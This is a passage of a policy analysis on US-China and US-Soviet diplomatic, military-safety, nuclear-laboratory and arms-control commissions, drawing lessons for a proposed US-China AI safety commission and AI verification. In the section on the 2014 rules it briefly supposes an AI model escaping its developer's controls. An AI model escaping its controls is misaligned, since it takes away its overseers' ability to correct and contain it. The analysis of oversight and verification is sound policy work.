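Trump and Xi chose a narrower design for the Board of Trade and Board of Investment. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced the plan in May 2026 and said working teams still had to settle the details, according to Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi to Set Up Trade and Investment Boards, China Says* (2026). Wang has no formal part in running the Board of Trade, whose principals are Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China.

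The Board of Trade's procedures, published on September 27, are two pages long. Deputies must meet at least once a quarter, and the principals meet "whenever necessary" to consider the deputies' proposals. An opinion article, the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. and China created a new 'Trade Board'* (2026), pointed out that the procedures do not explain how the principals make decisions or who judges whether a government has kept an agreement. The lack of a procedure for judging compliance is the more serious problem, and the older dialogues had no such procedure either.

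Both governments have approved lists of goods for the tariff cuts that the board recommended in September. The American list has 77 categories of Chinese consumer goods, and the Chinese list has 1,619 lines, mostly farm products, coal, cosmetics, wood and medical devices, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China “30-for-30” Tariff Lists Are Out, But Rates And Timing Are Not* (2026). Neither list includes new rates or starting dates.

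By November the two governments disagreed about who should act first. China said it would buy more American farm goods only if both sides carried out the tariff cuts. Bessent told He Lifeng that progress depended on concrete results, according to The Korea Times' *US urged Beijing to implement commitments of Busan trade deal, Treasury says* (2026). In May, China had promised to buy $17 billion of American farm goods a year, in addition to soybeans. But its non-soybean purchases were heading for a seven-year low, according to a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026). Trump said in Shenzhen on November 19 that the board had brought "greater balance" to trade, but this was premature because the tariff plan was still not final.

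The Board of Trade has started its technical work. Its agriculture group met for the first time in Beijing on November 23 and 24 to discuss product rules and market access, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The Board of Investment is still only a forum for discussion.

In *USCBC Comment on the US-China Board of Trade* (2026), the US-China Business Council, which represents 270 American companies, asked for ministers to meet quarterly and staff monthly, with permanent technical groups and a fast procedure for disputes. It argued that earlier mechanisms had shown the need for sustained follow-up. It was still asking Washington to enforce promises from the 2020 trade deal, such as a 24-month limit on Chinese reviews of genetically modified crops. The council wanted the trade ministries to lead the board and the State Department to take part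 as one of several agencies.

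## Military safety talks and nuclear laboratory exchanges

Specialists ran the two longest US–China security arrangements. Naval and air officers have met since 1998 under a maritime safety agreement, and China has interrupted the meetings several times without leaving the agreement. In the 1990s, scientists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material. Accusations of Chinese espionage ended their programme in 1999, and the weapons laboratories have not resumed it.

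### What the maritime agreement requires

US Defense Secretary William Cohen and China's defence minister, General Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on January 19, 1998. The text, *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America*, has nine short articles and commits the two defence ministries to little more than meetings. Unlike the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, it has no rules on how ships and aircraft should behave near each other.

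The main meeting takes place every year, lasts two or three days and alternates between the countries. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which can include officials from the foreign ministry. Working groups of specialists study particular subjects and report back. Either side can propose a special meeting about a specific concern, but the other has to agree to it.

At the end of the annual meeting, the heads of delegation sign a summary in English and Chinese. They may publish the summary but must keep the details of their talks confidential. A government that cannot take part only has to notify the other in writing, and it can leave the agreement with three months' notice.

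Both sides must also approve every agenda item, so either can block a meeting. In December 2020, Chinese officers did not join a planned video conference after the two militaries failed to agree on what it would cover.

The United States and China have disagreed from the start about military intelligence gathering off a country's coast. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. The United States holds that its forces may still gather intelligence in those waters and the airspace above them, and China objects. Washington saw the maritime talks as one way to resolve this disagreement, according to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*. The talks have not resolved it, and it was an underlying cause of the worst accident between the two militaries since they signed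 the agreement.

### The collision near Hainan

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

The maritime agreement was of little use during the crisis. It provided no emergency line, and American officials had trouble getting their Chinese counterparts to answer the phone. Diplomats ended the standoff when the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, gave Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. China then released the crew.

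The two militaries held a special meeting on Guam in September, more than five months after the collision, to discuss how to avoid another one. A joint commission on AI would probably work at a similar pace. It could review an accident and change procedures afterwards, but in the first hours the two governments would need the separate AI incident channel.

### The rules of 2014

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced two military memoranda in Beijing in November 2014. Under the first, each military would voluntarily notify the other of major activities, beginning with new defence policies and strategies, and the two would arrange to observe some of each other's exercises.

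The second memorandum supplied the rules of behaviour missing from the 1998 agreement. NBR's *Official Statements and Documents*, a collection from an American research institute, lists it with a supplement from September 2015. The original rules covered ships and discouraged captains from simulating attacks, for example by aiming guns or fire-control radar at the other side's vessel. The supplement covered aircraft. Pilots were to keep a safe distance and avoid rude language and gestures.

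These rules gave officers at the maritime talks a standard both militaries had accepted, against which they could compare each crew's actions in an encounter from the previous year. An AI working group could review incidents in the same way if the governments first agreed on what a developer should do when a model escapes its controls.

The rules did not stop dangerous encounters. China intercepted an American plane over the East China Sea in June 2016, nine months after the aircraft supplement. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that in October 2023 the Pentagon said it had logged about 300 unprofessional and potentially dangerous incidents since September 2021. That is an American count, and China considers many of the American patrols to be the provocation.

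### Suspension and resumption

China cancelled the maritime meetings, talks between regional commanders and talks between defence policy officials in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says Beijing responded by suspending the hotline, but China's announced measures covered meetings, not telephone lines.

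The distinction made little difference six months later, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on February 4, 2023. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment worked, but Chinese officials treated taking the call as a favour they could refuse a government that had offended them.

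The founding text of an AI channel could require a duty officer to reply within a set number of hours, even if only to confirm receipt. China could still refuse to answer, but it would find the refusal harder to present as an ordinary diplomatic protest.

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks when they met on November 15, 2023. The maritime working group met in Honolulu in April 2024, for the first time since a video meeting in December 2021, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). CNN (2024) reported that each side sent 18 representatives. The group had last met in person in 2019, according to Inside Defense, although China's Covid-19 restrictions account for part of that gap. China's defence ministry presented the meeting as carrying out the two presidents' agreement, according to CGTN (2024), a Chinese state broadcaster.

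A senior American military official told reporters at the time that unsafe encounters had declined in recent months. He would not say why, but said American behaviour had not changed. The decline began before the working group met, so the meeting cannot have caused it. Beijing more likely ordered Chinese crews to act more safely, and the timing suggests a connection with the thaw between the presidents.

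The two militaries met again in Qingdao, China, from November 6 to 8, 2024. They held the year's second working group and then the annual plenary, where a US Marine Corps major general and a Chinese rear admiral led the delegations, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. The 1998 agreement was still in place after the suspension, so officials could return to its timetable without negotiating a new one.

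### The crisis memorandum of 2026

At the September 2026 summit in Washington, the two governments agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

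Defence officials discussed practical measures in Washington on November 2 and 3. Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei the Chinese side. UA.News calls this the first meeting of their working group on crisis communication, but China's defence ministry counted it as the fourth, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting. The Chinese figure is more plausible, because the group had already met in 2020.

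The memorandum was still unsigned on November 16. China had proposed it, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover, Kommersant reported. Experts cited in the same report thought the existing arrangements, including the maritime agreement, could handle accidental collisions but not a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. They also thought the working group was too junior to handle such a crisis.

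An AI commission could face the same disagreement inside the American government. The Secretary of State, as co-chair, would first have to agree on the commission's scope with the White House and the Pentagon, and the Pentagon would resist any limit on military AI. If they could not agree, the American side would have no position to present to China.

### How weapons scientists came to work together

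The laboratory exchange grew out of personal contacts that began when the two countries restored relations. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to China's weapons programme, visited the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in 1978. He later arranged for Harold Agnew, the laboratory's former director, to see China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took rock samples home, according to Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped create the exchange, so he has a stake in how people remember it.

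A second American group visited Lop Nur in 1990. Three of its five members worked in or with foreign intelligence analysis, and Hecker thinks the Chinese knew which two were full-time weapons scientists. What the Americans learned about the tunnels helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese nuclear tests more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). When a Chinese delegation asked to see the American test site in Nevada in return, the Department of Energy refused.

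Hecker worried about nuclear security after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its weapons laboratories were short of money, and American scientists were helping them guard their plutonium and enriched uranium. On his first trip to China, in March 1994, he saw civilian nuclear facilities where safety and security practices were poor or absent. He proposed a programme that would start with basic science and nuclear security and might later cover the safety of weapons.

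The State Department approved a narrower version in July 1994, limited at first to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Nancy Prindle, who managed China programmes at Sandia, described how it worked in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Three American weapons laboratories took part: Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

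The programme was unofficial, and government officials did not take part in the exchanges, but a group from six American agencies, chaired by the State Department, supervised the work and reviewed the results. In China, a committee of weapons scientists approved each project, and a defence commission provided the money and final approval. Unlike in its programme with Russia, the United States sent no money to China, and each side contributed its own people and equipment.

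Yang had advised Hecker that there should be "no mixing" of science and government. If Hecker came to China as a scientist, he could deal with the weapons academy directly, but if he came as an official, he would have to go through the defence commission. The distinction made visits easier to arrange because the academy's director could approve foreign scientists himself.

Hecker disliked how closely Washington supervised the programme. He thought officials had extended it to more laboratories while limiting its subjects, and that the Americans had lost touch with the Chinese weapons scientists they had come to know. Prindle said this supervision gave the programme its authority. Governments that wanted AI developers to test models together would also have to choose between giving specialists freedom and keeping enough control to defend the work politically.

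### The demonstration near Beijing

The laboratories held workshops in 1996 and 1997 to choose subjects and began joint projects in 1997. Their largest was a demonstration of how to protect, control and account for nuclear material. Hecker dates it to June 1998, while Prindle, who wrote beforehand, expected it in July.

Chinese and American scientists demonstrated ways to secure and track nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre outside Beijing. They used a vault-like room that contained real nuclear material. The Chinese provided the room, the material and instruments that measured the material without damaging it. The Americans provided sensors to detect intruders, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and software to keep track of the material. Scientists from the two sides had worked together beforehand to agree on the specifications.

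The aim was to show Chinese officials and managers how these parts could form a single system. Sensors would register if someone opened the vault, and if material went missing, a new measurement would no longer match the accounts. The equipment was for China's own use, so American inspectors gained no right to check anything. But building it together let each side see how the other measured and recorded material, without either opening a weapons site.

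The scientists also worked on methods for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. From June 1997 they compared computer models that could trace radioactive particles in the air back to their source. By 1998 they were discussing joint practice inspections. Filarowski (1998) presented these at a seminar in Shanghai, in *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises*. CTBT stands for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and OSI for on-site inspection.

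A workshop on export controls also went well. Eighteen scientists from the weapons academy travelled 28 hours to Beijing in August 1997 to hear how American laboratories advised the US government on which nuclear technologies to control. China's cabinet issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, but the workshop cannot have prompted them, because such rules take more than a few days to write. The US embassy valued the workshop as the only access to the military side of China's nuclear programme.

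American scientists proposed that both countries record the ground vibrations from mining explosions, so that analysts would not mistake such explosions for nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests refused outright because the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been. It had good reason to worry, given what the Americans had already learned from visiting the test site.

Joint AI tests could also reveal secrets, so negotiators could start as the nuclear scientists did, with a test system that neither side uses for anything important. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also draws on past cooperation and calls for research on verification tools that both countries can trust.

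### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its investigation to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had approached the Central Intelligence Agency in Taiwan with documents showing that China had details of the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead.

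The committee finished its classified report in January 1999 and published a declassified version that May. It concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons. The *New York Times* had already reported suspicions about Los Alamos in March, and two days later the laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. He spent months in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations serious.

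Both governments then helped end the exchange. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and China cut off the American laboratories completely for several years.

Several experts thought the report went too far. Scholars at Stanford University found that some of its facts were wrong and that "a number of conclusions are… unwarranted", as Hecker quotes them. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah judged that China had obtained classified information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. It also recommended a separate assessment of the value and risks of scientific contacts.

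Lawrence Livermore's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) defended the exchange against the suggestion that contacts had been uncontrolled, saying that elaborate controls had existed from the beginning. It was defending the laboratory's own conduct, but Prindle had described the supervision in detail before the scandal, which supports the laboratory's account.

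The joint projects also could not have been the source of the information in the informant's documents, because he produced them in 1995 and the projects did not start until 1997. The dates do not rule out the earlier visits, which began in the 1970s. Even so, the committee's critics could accept that China had spied and still oppose ending the programme.

Espionage would threaten an AI commission in the same way, even if its own staff were not involved. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Strict controls did not protect the nuclear scientists when members of Congress turned against contact with China. An AI working group would need to tell Congress regularly what information it shared and what the United States received in return.

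### Attempts to restart, and a centre in Beijing

In 2004 Hu Side, who had led the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume the work. General Qian Shaojun, who was responsible for China's nuclear weapons research, first required a letter from the Department of Energy stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

The condition was partly about pride. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox report and concluded that their celebrated bomb designers were thieves, and even relatives of the scientists doubted them. Linton Brooks, the American official in charge, persuaded colleagues that the exchange had been legal, but he could not get the Bush administration to write that it had been beneficial. The Obama administration did not write the letter either.

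The two countries continued to cooperate through civilian institutions instead. They held another demonstration of security technology in Beijing in 2005. Before the 2008 Olympics, they improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material near the venues. Chinese scientists had instructions not to call any of this "lab-to-lab" cooperation.

In 2011 the United States and China agreed to create a Center of Excellence for nuclear security, which opened in Beijing on March 18, 2016. It trains people from China and the wider region to protect nuclear material and detect smuggling. American and Chinese physicists worked together there, according to 1619 Education.

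The US and Chinese weapons laboratories did not resume their exchange. Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, argued in 2014 for restarting it with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Hecker believes the cooperation improved security at all of China's nuclear sites, because the civilian institute passed on what it had learned to the weapons academy. But he concedes that the Americans could no longer observe the military sites directly after 1999 and do not know how much changed there. The Chinese academy continued to work with Russia's weapons laboratories.

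### American visits to Chinese buyers

A less well-known arrangement lets American officials check controlled goods inside China. In April 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's commerce ministry exchanged letters on end-use visits, in which officials visit the buyer of an American product and confirm that the product is at the location listed on the export licence. An American export control officer in Beijing requests each visit, and the Chinese ministry arranges it and accompanies the officer.

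These checks are close to inspections, but only the United States conducts them, and each visit depends on the Chinese ministry's cooperation. For years, delays had few consequences. Under a policy Washington introduced in October 2022, if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, the Commerce Department could put the buyer on a list of companies it had been unable to verify. After another 60 days, it could impose much tighter restrictions. China began allowing more visits, and that December the department removed 25 Chinese companies from the list after checking them.

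The fixed deadline is the useful feature for an AI commission, because without one an inspector with a right of entry can still wait indefinitely for a host to choose a date. The American penalty worked because Chinese companies wanted American goods, so it would not work on companies that could buy their chips elsewhere. It also would not help Chinese inspectors who wanted to visit a data centre in the United States.

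### The foreign ministries' arms control talks

The foreign ministries tried their own dialogue on arms control. On November 6, 2023, Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese ministry's arms control department, in Washington. The American side asked for more openness about China's growing nuclear arsenal and proposed steps to reduce risk, such as advance notice of missile launches. American officials later said they had received no substantive reply.

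On July 17, 2024, China announced that it had suspended the talks because the United States continued to sell weapons to Taiwan. The State Department had arranged the meeting on nuclear risk, but it also approves those sales. It could not offer to stop them for the sake of the talks, because American policy and law support arming Taiwan.

China kept some security contacts open this time. Four months later it hosted the American officers in Qingdao for the maritime talks, which it had cancelled over Taiwan in 2022. Beijing evidently chooses which channel to close in each dispute. The Qingdao meeting had the advantages of a binding agreement, a modest agenda and officers on both sides who wanted to avoid a collision. China had less to gain from nuclear talks, since its arsenal is much smaller than America's and it saw little reason to reveal more about it. In July 2026 Hecker described official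 nuclear cooperation between the two countries as essentially nonexistent.

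## The US–Soviet commissions that policed arms limits

From 1972, the United States administered limits on nuclear weapons through a series of joint commissions, first with the Soviet Union and then with Russia. No US–China arrangement combined agreed limits with routine inspections by both sides, so evidence on how such a commission works has to come from other cases. The US–Soviet commissions settled many small disputes in private, but serious violations went unresolved unless the political leaders of the country at fault decided to correct them.

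### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the two governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect underground explosions, but seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted the right to inspect some of the doubtful sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

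Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Neither came from a technical calculation, as War on the Rocks points out. Inspections also gave the visitors a chance to spy. Suppose a country had 100 doubtful tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 3 percent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 percent chance with seven. Seismic data would have helped them choose better, but neither number of visits would have made detection close to certain.

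The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, so a compromise on five inspections might not have produced a treaty. The treaty they did sign that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. Both countries carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

### A commission without inspectors

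The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspectors, so each government relied on its own satellites and other "national technical means" to monitor the other. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its weapons from them. The ABM Treaty also called for a Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about compliance, which the two governments set up that December.

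Each side of the Standing Consultative Commission had a commissioner, a deputy and a staff of advisers. The first American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, came from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and had a general as his deputy, while the Soviet Union appointed a general as commissioner and an ambassador as deputy. They met in Geneva at least twice a year and took turns in the chair. Under the commission's nine short regulations, either commissioner could raise any subject within its remit, even without notice, and could call an extra session. The US–China maritime agreement gives officers neither right.

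The regulations also barred the commission from publishing its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, defended this rule at a closed Senate hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Graybeal said privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders declared it a violation. He added that the rule did not stop the US government from publishing results, and Moscow objected when Washington released a compliance paper in 1978. Both men were defending their own work, but the hearing record describes enough cases to test their claims.

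An American complaint began when intelligence analysts reported Soviet activity that might violate the agreements. An interagency group compared the evidence with the text and set out options. The president then decided whether to raise the matter. If he did, the US commissioner presented it in Geneva under instructions, and analysts checked the Soviet explanation against later satellite observations.

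In 1973, for example, the United States noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. If they were for missiles, they broke the freeze. Soviet officials said the silos housed launch-control equipment. Further intelligence supported this account, and Washington closed the case in early 1977. The United States also complained that a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, which the ABM Treaty might have prohibited. The Soviet side denied any violation, but the activity stopped soon afterwards.

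The Soviet Union also had a reasonable complaint. From 1973, American crews working on missile silos covered them with shelters of about 2,700 square feet to keep out the weather, and Soviet satellites could not see through the shelters. The United States cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

The commission was less useful when an agreement's text was vague. The Interim Agreement restricted "heavy" missiles without defining them, because Soviet negotiators had refused a definition. When Moscow deployed the SS-19, a much larger missile than the one it replaced, the United States could complain but could not call it a violation. The two sides did not settle what counted as "heavy" until they wrote weight limits into the SALT II treaty of 1979.

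The commission spent most of its time on procedures, such as how to dismantle a launcher so that nobody could quickly reuse it, and only a small part on complaints. The commissioners finished two sets of these rules in June 1974, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed them a few weeks later. Buchheim told the senators that the Soviet side insisted on roughly equal numbers of complaints and would find one against the United States if Soviet conduct was getting too much attention. American officials on an AI commission should expect the same from China, and the United States would probably do it too.

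### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help direct a defence of the whole territory. In July 1983 American intelligence detected an interior radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointing northeast across the Soviet Union. Construction had begun about four years earlier, so satellites had not detected it promptly.

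*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes what followed in the commission, based on a leaked secret report. General Richard Ellis, by then the American commissioner, asked the Soviet side to stop building the radar until the two sides had resolved the dispute. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge groundless and said the radar would track spacecraft. Ellis replied that the radar could not observe Soviet spacecraft launching or landing from its position, but filled the last gap in the Soviet missile warning network.

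The Americans had the better technical argument, but the commission had no neutral member to say so. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration had also reduced the commission's role during its first term.

Soviet officials knew they had a weak case. In a December 1986 note, later published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's staff, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Another internal paper in the university's collection listed dismantling the radar as a last resort, in return for a promise that both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. It suggested leaving the lesser American accusations to the commission.

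Pride was part of the difficulty. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the radar had become a matter of "face", with each side determined not to give way. During an August 1988 review of the treaty, a Soviet negotiator informally suggested that the two countries jointly run the radar to track objects in deep space, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. William Burns, the head of the American delegation, answered that the radar had to come down. The U.S. government's *United States Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) said the United States could not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood.

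The foreign ministers took over the search for a solution. Secretary of State George Shultz and his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, discussed several options, including a space facility on the same site, according to the U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*. In September 1989 Shevardnadze told Shultz's successor, James Baker, that Moscow would dismantle the station completely. On October 23 he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Demolition began in May 1990, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

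More than six years had passed since the discovery. The commission had helped by putting on record an explanation that the Americans could disprove. Moscow probably acted because it wanted the new treaty and had leaders who were willing to admit mistakes. Duffy and Loukiantzev similarly concluded that, overall, the commission resolved disputes productively except when political relations were most hostile.

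Shevardnadze also implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about the radar's purpose. Katayev's note shows that at least some party officials knew the truth by 1986, but Shevardnadze may not have known it from the start. A foreign minister co-chairing an AI commission could likewise defend a project in good faith because the army or a company had described it falsely.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

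The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to include on-site inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years. Under Article IX of the *INF Treaty Text* (1987), each government updated its list of missiles and sites every six months. It also gave 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles, and reported any move of a missile between sites within 48 hours after the move ended.

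Inspectors first had to check that the lists were accurate. In 60 days in 1988, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union had many more sites to inspect. After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

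Each country also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. The Americans chose Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains. Lifflander (2012) recalled in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* that the town was then closed to foreigners. The factory there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned. The Americans worried that a banned missile could leave the factory inside the canister of an SS-25, a long-range missile that remained legal. So eight times a year, inspectors could pick a canister at random and have its end opened, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

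The Soviet team watched the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which the United States had offered to make the arrangement reciprocal. Between 400 and 500 vehicles left the plant each week. The Americans had to declare any that was big enough to hold a stage of the banned Pershing II missile and send it down a separate road to the inspectors, who checked the cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod. Cargo no more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across could not be the missile's first stage. The inspectors also walked the two-mile fence at random times.

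With this method, each side learned what it needed to know without letting foreigners into its workshops. It would be harder to use at a data centre, because nothing large has to leave the building.

The treaty's joint body, the Special Verification Commission, began meeting in Geneva in June 1988. Practical problems at the two factories were major topics for its first 18 months, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In a December 1989 memorandum, for example, the two governments shortened the 3.68-metre limit to 3.25 metres. The American post at Votkinsk needed housing, an office building and ten cargo flights of furniture and equipment. After a year, its most important machine, an imaging system for looking inside railcars, still did not work. A government that signs an AI inspection agreement should not expect useful results in the first months.

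All these inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Later, the United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a new missile with a banned range. The treaty required the commission to meet if either side asked, as Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) noted. Washington asked for a meeting in October 2016. The November session made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

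At another session in December 2017, the Americans reportedly gave the missile's serial number and the date and place of a launch. According to the Carnegie Moscow Center, Russia replied that the treaty permitted the tests. American officials had been able to show which way the Krasnoyarsk radar faced, but they could not prove this missile's range without revealing more of their intelligence. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

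### New START and the end of inspections

Most complaints were much smaller than these. In 1995, for example, the United States objected that Russia was flying American inspectors to their sites in cargo planes not equipped for passengers. Russia promised to stop, and the United States declared in the 1991 START treaty's commission that the matter was resolved, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995).

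New START, which entered into force in February 2011, was the last treaty in the series. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two sides exchanged data on their weapons, gave every long-range missile and heavy bomber its own identification number, and notified each other of changes. Each could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the U.S. State Department.

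Inspections were spot checks on the data. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The older START treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each launcher, so inspectors did not need this count, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. New START limited the warheads actually deployed, and satellites could not see how many were inside a missile.

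The system worked well at first. Each side used all 18 inspections in 2011, and by the following year they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). A Bilateral Consultative Commission handled disputes and technical decisions, such as how many missile launches the two sides would share flight data on each year.

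Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19. The United States said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors again from June 2022, but in August Russia refused an American visit, according to the U.S. State Department (2023). Russia then postponed the commission's meeting in November (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*). The commission should have dealt with the refused inspection, but it could not meet without both members.

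Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. On March 2, Secretary of State Antony Blinken urged Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov in New Delhi to reverse the decision, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Russia kept the suspension in place. The ministers' rank had helped in the Krasnoyarsk dispute, when Moscow wanted a new treaty, but it made no difference during the war in Ukraine. Washington called the suspension legally invalid and withheld some of its own data in response. Russia said it would still announce launches of long-range missiles under a separate 1988 agreement.

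The treaty expired in February 2026, after almost six years without inspections. By the end of 2024 the U.S. State Department (2025) could no longer certify that Russia was complying. Schneider (2026), a critic of Russian compliance, argues that Russia could have added many warheads to its missiles during that time. He shows only that this was possible, but nobody outside Russia can now disprove it by counting warheads. Such fears can push the other side to build more weapons.

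### Rules at sea without limits

The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed the day before the SALT agreements of May 1972, required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks. Naval officers met every year to go through complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy, so the two sides had no arsenal to count. They also had little reason to cheat, since both navies wanted to avoid collisions. This is probably why Duffy and Loukiantzev judged the annual meetings favourably without making an exception for hostile periods.

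The agreement could not settle a dispute over warships' legal right to pass through Soviet waters. Because of that dispute, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988. Baker and Shevardnadze signed a common interpretation of the right in September 1989, at the same meeting where Shevardnadze promised to dismantle the radar. An AI commission with no limits to enforce could divide its work the same way, with ministers taking on the disagreements behind the incidents.

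### What is different about China

The United States and China have never concluded a bilateral treaty limiting their weapons, so their officials have no shared experience of drafting definitions, receiving declarations or escorting inspectors. China does have some experience with other countries. In 1997 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian states to limit forces near their shared borders, with mutual inspections, and it accepts international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Beijing therefore objects to particular kinds of access rather than to inspection in general.

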